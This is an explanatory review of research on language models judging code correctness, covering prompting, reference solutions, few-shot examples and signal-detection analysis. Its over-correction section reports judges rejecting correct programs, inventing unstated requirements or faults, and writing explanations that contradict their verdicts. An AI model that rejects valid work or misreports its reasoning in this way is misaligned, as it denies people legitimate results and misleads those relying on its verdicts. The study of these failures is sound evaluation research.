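Adding three solved examples to CodeJudge lowered performance by 3.8 points with a reference and 4.5 without, slightly more than adding chain of thought did. Adding them to the chain-of-thought prompt made little difference, raising performance by 0.6 points in one case and lowering it by 0.9 in the other. Tong and Zhang suggest that a model shown fewer than four examples may follow them too closely and generalise less well.

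CodeJudge's advantage over the plain prompt was larger on harder tasks. On 100 competition problems from the APPS benchmark, CodeJudge raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 52.7% to 68.3% with a reference and from 40.3% to 57.0% without one. Without a reference, the judge was still poor, and its verdicts had a correlation of only 0.15 with the test results, compared with 0.50 on HumanEval-X.

A judge can go further and explore several lines of reasoning instead of writing one. *MCTS-Judge* (2025) does this with a tree search. On HumanEval-X, APPS and BigCodeBench (a benchmark of practical tasks that call many libraries), the method was more accurate than the plain prompt, ICE-Score and CodeJudge with all five models tested. The paper classes CodeJudge as fast, intuitive "System 1" thinking, although Tong and Zhang had presented it as a way to make models think slowly. The meaning of "reasoning judge"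 has evidently shifted as prompts and models have grown more elaborate.

The results are less encouraging for code from real projects. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) used CoderEval, a benchmark of Java and Python functions, some of which depend on third-party libraries. They first removed problems with unreliable tests, such as those where the published solution failed or an empty function passed, which left 374 of 460 problems. Eight models then judged, without seeing a reference solution, 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions written by people or by the same eight models.

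Each judge received four prompts. One asked for only a verdict, and another asked for a verdict and a rationale. A third was a chain-of-thought prompt that used Kojima and colleagues' two-call method, and the fourth was a version of CodeJudge's prompt.

Crupi and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure the judges' agreement with the tests, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The four largest judges scored as follows.

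| Judge and language | Verdict only | Verdict and rationale | Chain of thought | CodeJudge's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, Java | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4-turbo, Python | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Java | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Python | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| CodeLlama 34B, Java | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| CodeLlama 34B, Python | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
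| DeepSeek Coder 33B, Java | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B, Python | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

For both GPT models, chain of thought raised kappa by 0.05 to 0.09 over a bare verdict in both languages. Asking for a rationale along with the verdict gave a smaller gain of 0.01 to 0.03, which fits the view that reasoning helps more when it comes before the verdict. By contrast, CodeLlama 34B's kappa on Java fell from 0.21 to 0.10. A kappa of about 0.2 on this many functions has a margin of error of roughly 0.05 either way, so many of the differences in the table could be noise. Crupi and colleagues conclude that the choice of prompt made little difference to their findings.

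Even the best result, GPT-4-turbo's 0.21 on Java with chain of thought, is not far above guessing. The model accepted 72% of the correct functions but 50% of the wrong ones. On an even mix of correct and wrong functions, it would be right 61% of the time. On Python, it rejected 54% of the correct functions and accepted 35% of the wrong ones.

The researchers also examined the causes of a sample of 15 false acceptances and 15 false rejections per judge. In 37% of the false acceptances, the judge missed a bug. In another 32%, it lacked context and did not know that the function needed some other part of the project. The most common cause of false rejections, at 33%, was invented faults. The judge criticised statements that were not in the code, or complained that a requirement was missing when the function met it. More careful reasoning could plausibly catch some of the missed bugs, but it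 can't supply missing context, and a longer analysis has more room for invented faults.

However, missing context is not the main reason for the low agreement. When Crupi and colleagues repeated the analysis with only functions that had no external dependencies, the findings did not change.

A further test examined whether the GPT judges had understood the programs they judged correctly. The researchers took 332 correct functions that both GPT models had accepted and made two versions of each, one with a small bug and one with a harmless change such as a renamed variable. Both models rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions, but GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the harmless Java versions and 36% of the harmless Python ones. Its correct verdicts were therefore less stable than its high detection rate for bugs suggests.

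### Repeating the comparison on models of 2026

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* is the closest thing to a repeat on current models, though it tested requests for explanations and fixes, not chain of thought as such. Six models from six companies, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, judged 1,036 short Python and Java programs whose labels had passed an audit. The models falsely rejected 10.6% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict, 14.0% when also asked for an explanation, and 16.0% when also asked for an explanation and a fix.

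The false acceptance rate fell only slightly, from 1.0% with the verdict alone to 0.8% with the explanation and fix. On an even mix of correct and buggy programs, accuracy would be 94.2% with the shorter prompt and 91.6% with the longer one. The explanation and fix were useful to a developer who wanted to know what was wrong, but asking for them did not make the verdict more accurate. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which this experiment repeated, also warns that detailed prompts can make models find faults in correct code.

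The models ran at their default or high reasoning settings, so they could reason before answering even when the prompt asked only for a verdict. These figures therefore don't compare reasoning with no reasoning. Telling a current model to answer directly may not solve this, since *Thinking Inertia* (2026) describes models that keep reasoning after being told not to. That reasoning probably affects the verdict, since Jiang and colleagues attribute the better judgments of thinking models to the tokens they use to analyse the code.

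### Why the results differ

*Bias in the Loop* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that code judges are sensitive to the choice of model, task format and prompt design. Four differences between the experiments explain much of the disagreement about chain of thought: how good the judge was without it, which model served as the judge, whether the judge had a reference solution, and what the researchers counted as the right answer.

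Tong and Zhang's full results for HumanEval-X, which include three open models besides GPT-3.5, show the effect of the starting point most clearly. These are the average accuracies over five programming languages.

| Judge | Plain, with reference | CodeJudge, with reference | Plain, no reference | CodeJudge, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 55.1% | 72.2% | 59.7% | 69.3% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 62.2% | 76.0% | 62.9% | 71.5% |
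| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.0% | 80.6% | 65.2% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 77.7% | 83.6% | 77.4% | 81.7% |

With a reference, the written analysis added 17 points for the weakest judge and about 5 for the two strongest. Without one, the gain fell steadily from 9.5 points to 4.3 across judges as their accuracy with the plain prompt rose. A more accurate judge has fewer mistakes to correct. If the trend continued, a generic request for reasoning would add little to a judge that is right 95% of the time.

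Weak judges do not always benefit from being asked to reason. Crupi and colleagues found that the smallest models stayed close to chance with every prompt, and several often failed to give a usable verdict. With chain of thought, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B gave no valid verdict for 22% of the Python functions. A model must be able to follow a few steps of the code before writing them down can help. CodeLlama 34B gained almost 14 points from CodeJudge's prompt on introductory tasks with a reference, but on CoderEval's Java functions it did worse with that prompt than when simply asked for a verdict.

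The measured effect of adding chain of thought depends as much on the baseline prompt as on the model, and studies can compare quite different pairs of prompts. Zhuo's baseline let GPT-3.5 return a score without writing anything else, which left room for chain of thought to help. Tong and Zhang added a chain-of-thought instruction to a prompt that already contained an analysis, CodeJudge, and the instruction made CodeJudge worse. Even the "plain" prompt used by Wang and colleagues led GPT-4o to comment on two aspects before giving the overall score.

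A judge given a reference solution can compare two programs, but without one it has to work out the correct behaviour from the task description. For GPT-3.5 on HumanEval-X, the reference helped more than the reasoning did. The plain prompt with a reference reached 76.0% accuracy, while CodeJudge without one reached 73.1%. For Llama-3 70B, reasoning helped more. Adding a reference to the plain prompt hardly changed its accuracy, and CodeJudge without a reference did better.

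There is no general rule for how reasoning and a reference combine. GPT-3.5 gained more from CodeJudge without a reference, while the three open models gained more with one. In Zhuo's experiment, the reference made little difference to GPT-3.5's scores without chain of thought, but slightly raised all six correlations with it. Zhuo interprets this to mean that the model needs to reason to use the reference. That is plausible, although the extra gains were all 0.011 or less.

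How much reasoning can help also depends on the kind of label. A developer grading a snippet's usefulness may forgive an unhandled input, but a test suite fails the whole program for it. Tracing that input step by step can reverse a correctness verdict, but it may move a usefulness score away from the human one. Tests also have faults, as the problems that Crupi and colleagues removed from CoderEval show.

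The programs being judged may matter more than the prompt. GPT-3.5 judged code with CodeJudge's prompt, without a reference, in both sets of correctness experiments. On HumanEval-X, which consists of introductory exercises, its verdicts correlated with the test results at 0.51 for Java and 0.63 for Python. On CoderEval, which uses functions from real projects, the kappa was 0.07 for Java and 0.06 for Python. The two measures are not identical, but both are 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. GPT-3.5 lost most of its ability to judge correctness on the functions from real projects, a far larger change than any prompt produced on either benchmark.

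## Why do judges that explain themselves reject more correct code?

Asking a judge to explain its verdict, or to explain it and correct the program, tends to make the judge accept fewer wrong programs but also reject more correct ones. Researchers call this tendency over-correction. The effect was mild in the six current models in the repeat experiment, but much larger in some older models in two earlier experiments.

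### Verdict, explanation and fix

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, took over 700 Python tasks from the benchmarks HumanEval (hand-written exercises), MBPP (basic programming problems) and QuixBugs (short algorithms with known bugs and their corrections). They gave three models each task's description and a correct solution, but no tests. The shortest prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement, yes or no. A longer one also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for a corrected program as well. Since every solution was correct, every "no" was a false rejection.

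| Judge and benchmark | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 47.6% | 78.0% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 36.3% | 61.8% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o, QuixBugs | 37.5% | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 40.9% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 33.5% | 35.1% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, QuixBugs | 27.5% | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HumanEval | 22.0% | 30.5% | 33.0% |
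| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MBPP | 43.1% | 33.9% | 44.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, QuixBugs | 20.0% | 22.5% | 25.0% |

GPT-4o rejected nearly nine in ten correct HumanEval solutions when it also had to explain and fix them. Gemini's rates changed by at most about six percentage points.

The experiment used only correct programs, so it could not show whether the longer prompts also helped the judges catch bugs. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, the same two researchers therefore paired each correct solution with a faulty one for the same task. They also replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added two open models. Each cell below gives the percentages for a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, and a verdict with an explanation and a fix, in that order.

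| Judge and benchmark | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 26.2, 58.5, 73.2 | 2.4, 0, 0 |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 35.9, 74.1, 87.9 | 3.7, 0, near 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 25.6, 23.2, 34.1 | 8.5, 7.3, 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 34.7, 35.1, 39.6 | 10.3, 11.1, 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval | 26.2, 34.1, 36.0 | 2.4, 1.2, 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | 58.5, 55.7, 62.3 | 6.6, 6.9, 5.4 |
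| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 57.3, 86.6, 84.1 | 17.1, 6.7, 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MBPP | 74.7, 91.9, 88.2 | 3.6, 0.4, 1.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, HumanEval | 35.9, 31.1, 48.8 | 6.7, 14.6, 4.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, MBPP | 60.9, 47.8, 74.3 | 5.3, 7.1, 4.3 |

QuixBugs has only 40 pairs, so its rates are less certain. GPT-4o's false rejection rate there rose from 35% to 45% and then 60%. Mistral accepted 40% of the buggy programs with each of the two shorter prompts and 27.5% with the longest.

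Adding a request for a fix to a prompt that already asked for an explanation raised false rejections on all three benchmarks for every model except Llama. Asking only for an explanation had mixed effects. It more than doubled GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval and MBPP, but it raised Llama's and lowered Mistral's on all three benchmarks.

Changes of ten points or less could be noise. The 2026 study reports a second set of results for the longest prompt, used as the baseline for testing a remedy. Claude rejects 46.0% of the correct HumanEval solutions in that set, compared with 36.0% in the first, and Gemini rejects 25.0%, compared with 34.1%. GPT-4o's verdict-only rejection rate on HumanEval also differs between the two studies, at 47.6% and 26.2%. However, the 47-point rise in GPT-4o's rejection rate in the second study is too large to dismiss as noise.

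Some of the rejections may also be defensible, because a task description can allow several behaviours and the benchmark's solution implements only one. The repeat on current models used audited labels, which may partly explain why its false rejection rates were much lower.

### What could cause the extra rejections

In both studies the models had to give the verdict before the explanation. The longest prompt in the 2026 study told the model to answer only YES or NO, then to explain and fix the code if the answer was NO. Prompts that ask for the verdict first are not chain-of-thought prompts, though Jin and Chen present the result as a surprise for chain-of-thought prompting. Only the request for an explanation or a fix could have changed the verdict, as in Chiang and Lee's experiment with summaries.

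Jin and Chen suggest that a model asked to justify and repair code starts to assume the code has a defect. The consistent effect of the fix request supports this, since asking for a fix implies that something is wrong. Judges also respond readily to how strict a prompt sounds. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), rewording a rubric from strict to lenient changed between 32.0% and 70.5% of four models' safety verdicts, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe".

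However, GPT-4o's false rejections still doubled with the prompt that added only an explanation, which asked why the code did or did not meet the requirement and so didn't presuppose a fault. Perhaps models tend to give verdicts that are easy to explain, as Chiang and Lee suspected, and a specific fault is easier to explain than the absence of faults. A direct test would be to ask the judge to argue that the program works and see whether false rejections fall, but neither study tried this.

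Judges also reject code for not meeting requirements that the task never stated. For example, a judge might reject the corrected function `sorted(set(nums))[-2]` because it raises an error for [5, 5], even though the task never specified what to return when there is no second-largest number.

The 2026 study sorted 4,190 explanations of false rejections by their main complaint. In 48.2%, the model claimed the program's logic was wrong, often without naming an input that would make the program fail. In another 14.1%, the model added a requirement that was not in the task, in 13.2% it alleged a boundary error such as `<` in place of `<=`, and in 11.7% it misread the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

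Invented requirements in the strict sense therefore account for about one false rejection in seven. These figures describe the explanations models write after rejecting correct code. They are not evidence that longer prompts make models invent more requirements, because the verdict-only prompt produces no explanations to compare.

A third possibility is that the explanation rationalises a verdict the model reached for other reasons. The 2026 study used GPT-4o to check whether each explanation supported its verdict. Most did, but when GPT-4o was the judge, 61 of its explanations contradicted the verdict, and in 93% of those cases it rejected the program while describing code that met the requirement. Gemini had 147 contradictions, and in 88% of them it did the opposite, accepting the program and then describing a fault.

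Judges can correctly reject code for the wrong reason. When judges given the longest prompt correctly rejected buggy code, their explanations matched the recorded type of bug in 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. They matched the recorded symptom in over 90% of cases, but a symptom can be as general as "incorrect output". Some of the mismatches were between similar types of bug. For example, one program counted a number's digits with a loop that stopped at 12 instead of 0. The judge identified that the loop ended too early but classified the bug as missing logic, while the recorded type was a wrong value.

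Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested rationalisation more directly, though on summaries and with small open models. They showed judges pairs of summaries with nearly the same content and changed only the labels naming the writers. The explanations changed substantially even when the verdict stayed the same. When the researchers first showed false labels and then revealed the true ones, judges with an ordinary prompt changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts.

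This fell to between 5% and 22% when the judge had to write notes that quoted evidence and could not be edited later, then score the summaries from those notes alone. Part of that stability comes from ties. Without any labels, judges using this method rated 82% to 94% of the pairs equal, but they almost never did so with the ordinary prompt. Tapwal and colleagues give no margins of error.

Rationalisation can explain why writing an explanation doesn't expose the judge's mistake, but it cannot alone explain why false rejections rise in the code experiments, because the explanation comes after the verdict. Putting the reasoning first gives the model a chance to detect the mistake, but it also lets an invented fault influence the verdict, as in the chain-of-thought failures that Tong and Zhang found.

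### Remedies

Jin and Chen tried two prompts that put the analysis before the verdict and dropped the request for a fix. In the first, the model lists what the code must do to meet the requirement, marks each item as satisfied or not, and then decides whether the code satisfies all the essential ones. In the second, the model summarises what the program should do, separately describes what the code does, and compares the two point by point.

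GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval fell from 47.6% with the verdict-only prompt to 28.0% with the list of obligations and 14.6% with the comparison. Each of the latter two prompts did better than the verdict-only prompt in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The exceptions include GPT-4o on MBPP, where the list of obligations raised false rejections from 36.3% to 51.7%.

These results fit the view that reasoning helps more when it comes first. But this test contained only correct programs, so a judge that accepted everything would get a perfect score. The prompts may have made the judges more accurate or just more likely to accept any program.

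The 2026 study tested a remedy that runs the code. When the judge rejects a program and proposes a fix, a filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description:

| Original program | Proposed fix | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Changed to "correct" |
| Passes | Fails | Changed to "correct" |
| Fails | Passes | Stays "wrong" |
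| Fails | Fails | Judge tries again, up to twice |

If a judge rejects `sorted(set(nums))[-2]` because it fails on `[5, 5]` and adds a check for that case, both versions still give the same results on every list with at least two distinct numbers. The filter therefore overturns the rejection unless the extra tests include `[5, 5]`.

With this filter, the average false rejection rate of the five models fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. False acceptances rose slightly in most cases, for example from 0% to 1.8% for GPT-4o on HumanEval. However, the filter relies on the benchmark's own tests, and a developer who already has good tests has little need for a judge. The study does not report how well the filter works with only the tests that GPT-4o wrote.

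### Strictness and discernment

A prompt can change how many programs a judge rejects without changing how well it tells correct programs from wrong ones. Suppose a judge reads 100 correct and 100 wrong programs and rates each one's chance of being wrong as low, medium or high.

| Suspicion | Correct programs | Wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 70 | 20 |
| Medium | 20 | 20 |
| High | 10 | 60 |

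Suppose a model judges 100 correct and 100 wrong programs by rating how suspicious each one is. With a lenient prompt (judge A), it rejects only the programs it rates highly suspicious. It accepts 90 correct programs and 40 wrong ones, so 150 of its 200 verdicts are right. With a strict prompt (judge B), it also rejects programs it rates moderately suspicious. It then accepts 70 correct programs and 20 wrong ones, so 150 verdicts are again right. Both judges are 75% accurate and give every program the same rating, but judge B has a lower cut-off for rejection.

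The cut-off matters as soon as the mix of programs changes. If 90% of the programs are correct, the accuracies are

A: 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.87

B: 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.71

If only 10% of the programs are correct, B is ahead with 79% to A's 63%. An experiment would therefore find that the strict prompt hurts when most of the code is correct and helps when most of it is wrong, even though the judge understands the programs equally well in both cases.

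Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, measures the two properties separately. Let H be the share of wrong programs that a judge rejects and F the share of correct programs that it rejects. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means better discernment, and a lower c means a stricter judge. For A and B, c falls from 0.51 to −0.16, while d′ is 1.53 and 1.37. The small difference in d′ arises because the invented suspicions do not follow a bell curve exactly.

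The same calculation on the 2026 study's HumanEval results gives the following values, with a standard correction for rates of zero.

| Judge | d′, verdict only | d′, explanation and fix | c, verdict only | c, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.55 | 2.13 | −0.65 | −1.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.55 | 2.72 | −0.65 | −1.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.01 | 1.98 | −0.35 | −0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.53 | −0.56 | −1.26 |
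| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.83 | 1.66 | −0.56 | −0.80 |

All five judges became stricter. Their discernment (d′) changed less, and with 164 programs of each kind, none of those changes is clearly larger than sampling error. GPT-4o's d′ with the longest prompt is especially uncertain because it accepted no buggy programs. When asked only for an explanation, GPT-4o had a d′ of 2.53, practically the same as with the verdict alone, although it rejected more than twice as many correct programs.

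*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern outside code. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria, sometimes alongside an account of how the recommending model had supposedly verified its choice. As these accounts grew more detailed, average accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, while d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68 and c fell from −0.94 to −1.58. The experiment shows that text around an answer can change how strict judges are. It doesn't show what causes the change in code judges, because these judges read another model's account instead of writing their own.

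Reasoning text can also make judges more lenient. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), Qwen3-8B passed 63.8% of answers when it saw them alone and 93.6% when it also saw the answering model's reasoning.

Whether extra strictness is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. On HumanEval, GPT-4o made 4 fewer false acceptances but 77 more false rejections with the longest prompt than with the verdict-only prompt. If correct and buggy programs are equally common, the longest prompt is better only if accepting a buggy program does at least 19 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. The ratio must be higher when most programs are correct.

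### Reasoning can narrow the spread of scores

Written reasoning can also remove information from a judge's scores. G-Eval's averaged scores work best when the underlying probabilities reflect the model's uncertainty. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that this uncertainty shrinks after the model writes an explanation. When GPT-4o rated replies from 1 to 9, the standard deviation of its score probabilities averaged about 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 points with it. The spread was narrower with reasoning in all twelve comparisons reported for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B.

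Suppose that half of the analyses a model might write for the second-largest function notice the repeated numbers and lead to a score of 2, while the other half miss them and lead to a 4. The expected score is 3, with a standard deviation of 1. But once the model has written one analysis, it gives nearly all the probability to either 2 or 4. In general, if s is the score and r the written reasoning,

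Var(s) = E[Var(s | r)] + Var(E[s | r])

A judge's uncertainty has two parts, the uncertainty that remains after a given piece of reasoning and the variation between different pieces of reasoning. Probabilities read after a single analysis reflect only the first part. Generating several analyses and averaging their scores would also capture the second but would take more computation, and Wang, Zhang and Choi did not test this.

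One of their benchmarks, *RewardBench* (2024), includes code. Its reasoning category has 1,431 pairs of answers, of which 984 match a correct program with a buggy one, 164 for each of six programming languages. The rest are mathematics. The researchers report no separate result for code, so the figures for the whole category are the closest available. These figures show how often the judge preferred the better answer, using average scores or preferences.

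| Judge | Separate scores, with reasoning | Separate scores, without | Direct comparison, with reasoning | Direct comparison, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.0% | 88.0% | 93.0% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2% | 81.9% | 78.3% | 64.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.2% | 77.5% | 63.8% | 50.6% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 61.3% | 77.6% | 69.8% | 44.1% |

Reasoning made little difference for GPT-4o. The three small models did 10 to 16 points worse with reasoning when they scored each answer separately, but 13 to 26 points better when they compared two answers directly. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that direct comparison is hard enough for small models that the benefit of reasoning outweighs the lost spread in their judgments.

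Reasoning also lowers accuracy less when the judge returns a single digit than when its score is a probability-weighted average of the possible scores. Across all of RewardBench, removing the reasoning from separate scoring raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when the researchers used this weighted average, but by only 1.4 points when they used the most probable score.

The prompt asked for a short explanation covering qualities such as helpfulness, depth and creativity. It did not tell the model to trace a program, so reasoning might help more with a prompt written for code. Reasoning also doesn't always narrow the spread. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a chain-of-thought prompt cut the share of near-certain scores from a 7B judge of images and text from 51.4% to 25.6%, and improved its correlations.

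A narrow spread of probabilities also makes over-correction harder to fix. If a judge gave its false rejections a lower probability than its correct ones, a developer could ignore the low-probability rejections without changing the prompt. In some models, stated confidence does not help either. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, the most over-strict judge reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

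## Do scored examples in the prompt help?

Putting already judged programs in the prompt helps some code judges and harms others. For capable models, the gains in accuracy are mostly a few percentage points. Larger gains occur, but several seem to come from a change in answer format or in how readily the judge accepts a program.

### What a scored example can convey

Suppose the prompt for judging `sorted(nums)[-2]` contains this shot:

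```
Task: Return how many distinct numbers a list contains.
Program: def count_distinct(nums): return len(nums)
Verdict: WRONG
```

The example sets the answer format, a single word in capitals. It also shows the judge how strict to be. The example's program is right for [1, 2, 3] but wrong for [5, 5, 3], so a program that works on only some inputs counts as WRONG. Repeated numbers break both programs, so the example points to a fault that the judge might otherwise overlook.

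On a graded scale, an example also shows what a score means. ICE-Score's correctness scale describes only 0 and 4, so a sample program scored 2 would give the judge something to compare the next program with.

An example with written reasoning adds a method:

```
Analysis: For [5, 5, 3] the program returns 3, but the list
contains only two distinct numbers.
Verdict: WRONG
```

A judge that imitates the reasoning in this example will try a list with repeats and find the fault in `sorted(nums)[-2]`. But it may copy only the verdict. It would then be right to reject the faulty function, but it would also wrongly reject the corrected one, `sorted(set(nums))[-2]`, which resembles the example just as closely.

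Anyone writing a prompt with scored examples has to decide how many to include, whether to use the same ones for every program or retrieve ones similar to the program being judged, and whether the examples should include reasoning. The order of the examples and the mix of verdicts can matter too.

### One example on CodeJudge-Eval

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of examples on CodeJudge-Eval, a benchmark they built from the 5,000 test problems of APPS. Sixteen language models each wrote a Python solution to every problem. The researchers ran each solution on its problem's tests and recorded whether each test ended in a correct output, a wrong output, a crash or a timeout after two seconds.

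They then dropped the problems with few tests, which left 457, and kept at most one randomly chosen solution per problem for each type of result. After they removed 134 empty files, 1,860 solutions remained. The judge has to name the type of result without running the code. It chooses from nine types in the hard setting, six in the middle setting and three in the easy setting.

| Class in the hard setting | Solutions | Class in the middle setting | Class in the easy setting |
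|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every test | 178 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Syntax error | 172 | Syntax error | Syntax error |
| Wrong answers only | 456 | Wrong answers only | Not accepted |
| Crashes only | 371 | Crashes only | Not accepted |
| Too slow only | 100 | Too slow only | Not accepted |
| Wrong answers and crashes | 261 | Two or more kinds of error | Not accepted |
| Wrong answers and too slow | 205 | Two or more kinds of error | Not accepted |
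| Crashes and too slow | 44 | Two or more kinds of error | Not accepted |
| All three | 73 | Two or more kinds of error | Not accepted |

In the easy setting, a judge that always chooses the most common class has an accuracy of 81.2% but a macro F1 of only 29.9 out of 100, so Zhao and colleagues recommend macro F1 as the main measure.

Twelve models served as judges, all from 2024 or earlier. The ordinary prompt asked for a single letter. One version included no example, another included one solved example, and a third included one example with written reasoning. Zhao and colleagues report all three versions for these models:

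| Judge and setting | No example | One example | One example with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, easy | 38.16 | 52.52 | 39.97 |
| GPT-4o, middle | 20.67 | 23.82 | 29.12 |
| GPT-4o, hard | 13.61 | 15.06 | 21.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, easy | 50.83 | 55.68 | 45.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, middle | 27.02 | 31.73 | 36.76 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hard | 19.05 | 20.50 | 27.91 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, easy | 18.68 | 35.62 | 39.21 |
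| GPT-3.5 Turbo, middle | 10.31 | 16.78 | 17.72 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, hard | 5.83 | 7.94 | 12.52 |

One plain example raised macro F1 in all nine rows. GPT-4o's largest gain was 14 points, in the easy setting, but its accuracy there rose only from 84.30% to 84.73%, or eight more correct verdicts out of 1,860. The gain came from the two rare classes, accepted programs and syntax errors. GPT-4o's F1 for the largest class must have been about 0.9 with either prompt, so its average F1 for the two rare classes must have risen from roughly 0.12 to 0.33. It recognised more of the rare cases but made nearly as many new mistakes on the common ones.

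Smaller models reacted very differently from one another. In the easy setting, the example doubled the macro F1 of Qwen2 7B, from 14.51 to 30.29, but lowered that of CodeLlama 7B from 21.15 to 4.56 and its accuracy from 59.8% to 7.9%. CodeLlama's new scores are close to those of a judge that accepts every program, which would have a macro F1 of 5.82 and an accuracy of 9.6%. Since the program in the example was correct, CodeLlama probably repeated the example's verdict for most programs. The example raised macro F1 for eight of the twelve models in the easy setting and for seven in the hard one.

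An example can also change the results by making a model's answers usable. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes wrote code or restated the problem when the prompt asked for a letter. In the hard setting, 48% of its replies contained no usable answer without an example, compared with 12% with one. Its macro F1 nevertheless fell from 7.69 to 4.19, so it got better at the format but not at judging. Format cannot explain GPT-4o's gain in the easy setting, where only 0.16% of its replies were unusable without an example. (How far it explains CodeLlama's fall is unclear, because the published failure rates for CodeLlama are an exact copy of another model's.)

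When Zhao and colleagues added a second and third example in the easy setting, macro F1 fell substantially. They suggest that longer prompts impair the models' reasoning. But each extra example also introduced another problem and another verdict, so length is only one possible cause. Three examples had also lowered CodeJudge's accuracy in Tong and Zhang's experiments.

### What the example with reasoning changed

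In the table, written reasoning seems to help with detailed verdicts and hurt with simple ones. Zhao and colleagues read the results this way too, and suggest that the easy setting doesn't need the detailed analysis shown in the example.

But the two kinds of example differed in more than the reasoning. The plain one used a problem about climbing stairs and a program that passed every test. The one with reasoning used a problem about counting certain stretches of a list, and its program failed. The program's logic was right, but its running time grew with the square of the list's length, so it was too slow for lists of up to 300,000 numbers. The instruction also changed, from answering directly with a letter to analysing the code first.

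The example's verdict could explain much of the pattern in the easy setting. GPT-4o and Claude did better after seeing an accepted program. After seeing a failing one, GPT-4o scored about the same as with no example, and Claude scored almost six points lower. One would expect this if these judges were too reluctant to accept programs and seeing an accepted one made them less so. GPT-3.5 does not fit this explanation, since it did best with the failing program.

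In the hard setting, the reasoning itself is more likely to have helped. The sample analysis considers wrong answers, crashes and running time in turn, and the nine classes are built from the same three faults. A judge that follows this procedure checks each fault separately before choosing a letter.

One published reply from Claude follows this pattern and reaches the correct class, "wrong answers only", but misstates what the program does. Claude says the code returns 0 for the input `[:||:]`, but tracing the code gives −1. The verdict is still correct because the right output is 6, so either value would be a wrong answer.

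Testing the effect of reasoning properly would require showing the same program with and without an analysis, and doing so for both a passing and a failing program. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EquiBench*, came closer to this by combining examples and reasoning in all four possible ways. Their judges had to decide whether two programs are equivalent, for instance whether they always produce the same output. Half of the 2,400 pairs were equivalent, and so were two of the four examples. These are the accuracies in percent:

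| Judge | No examples | No examples, with reasoning | Four examples | Four examples, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 62.5 | 66.5 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.2 | 60.2 | 63.5 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.0 | 63.3 | 66.9 | 62.5 |
| o1-mini | 71.5 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 71.9 |

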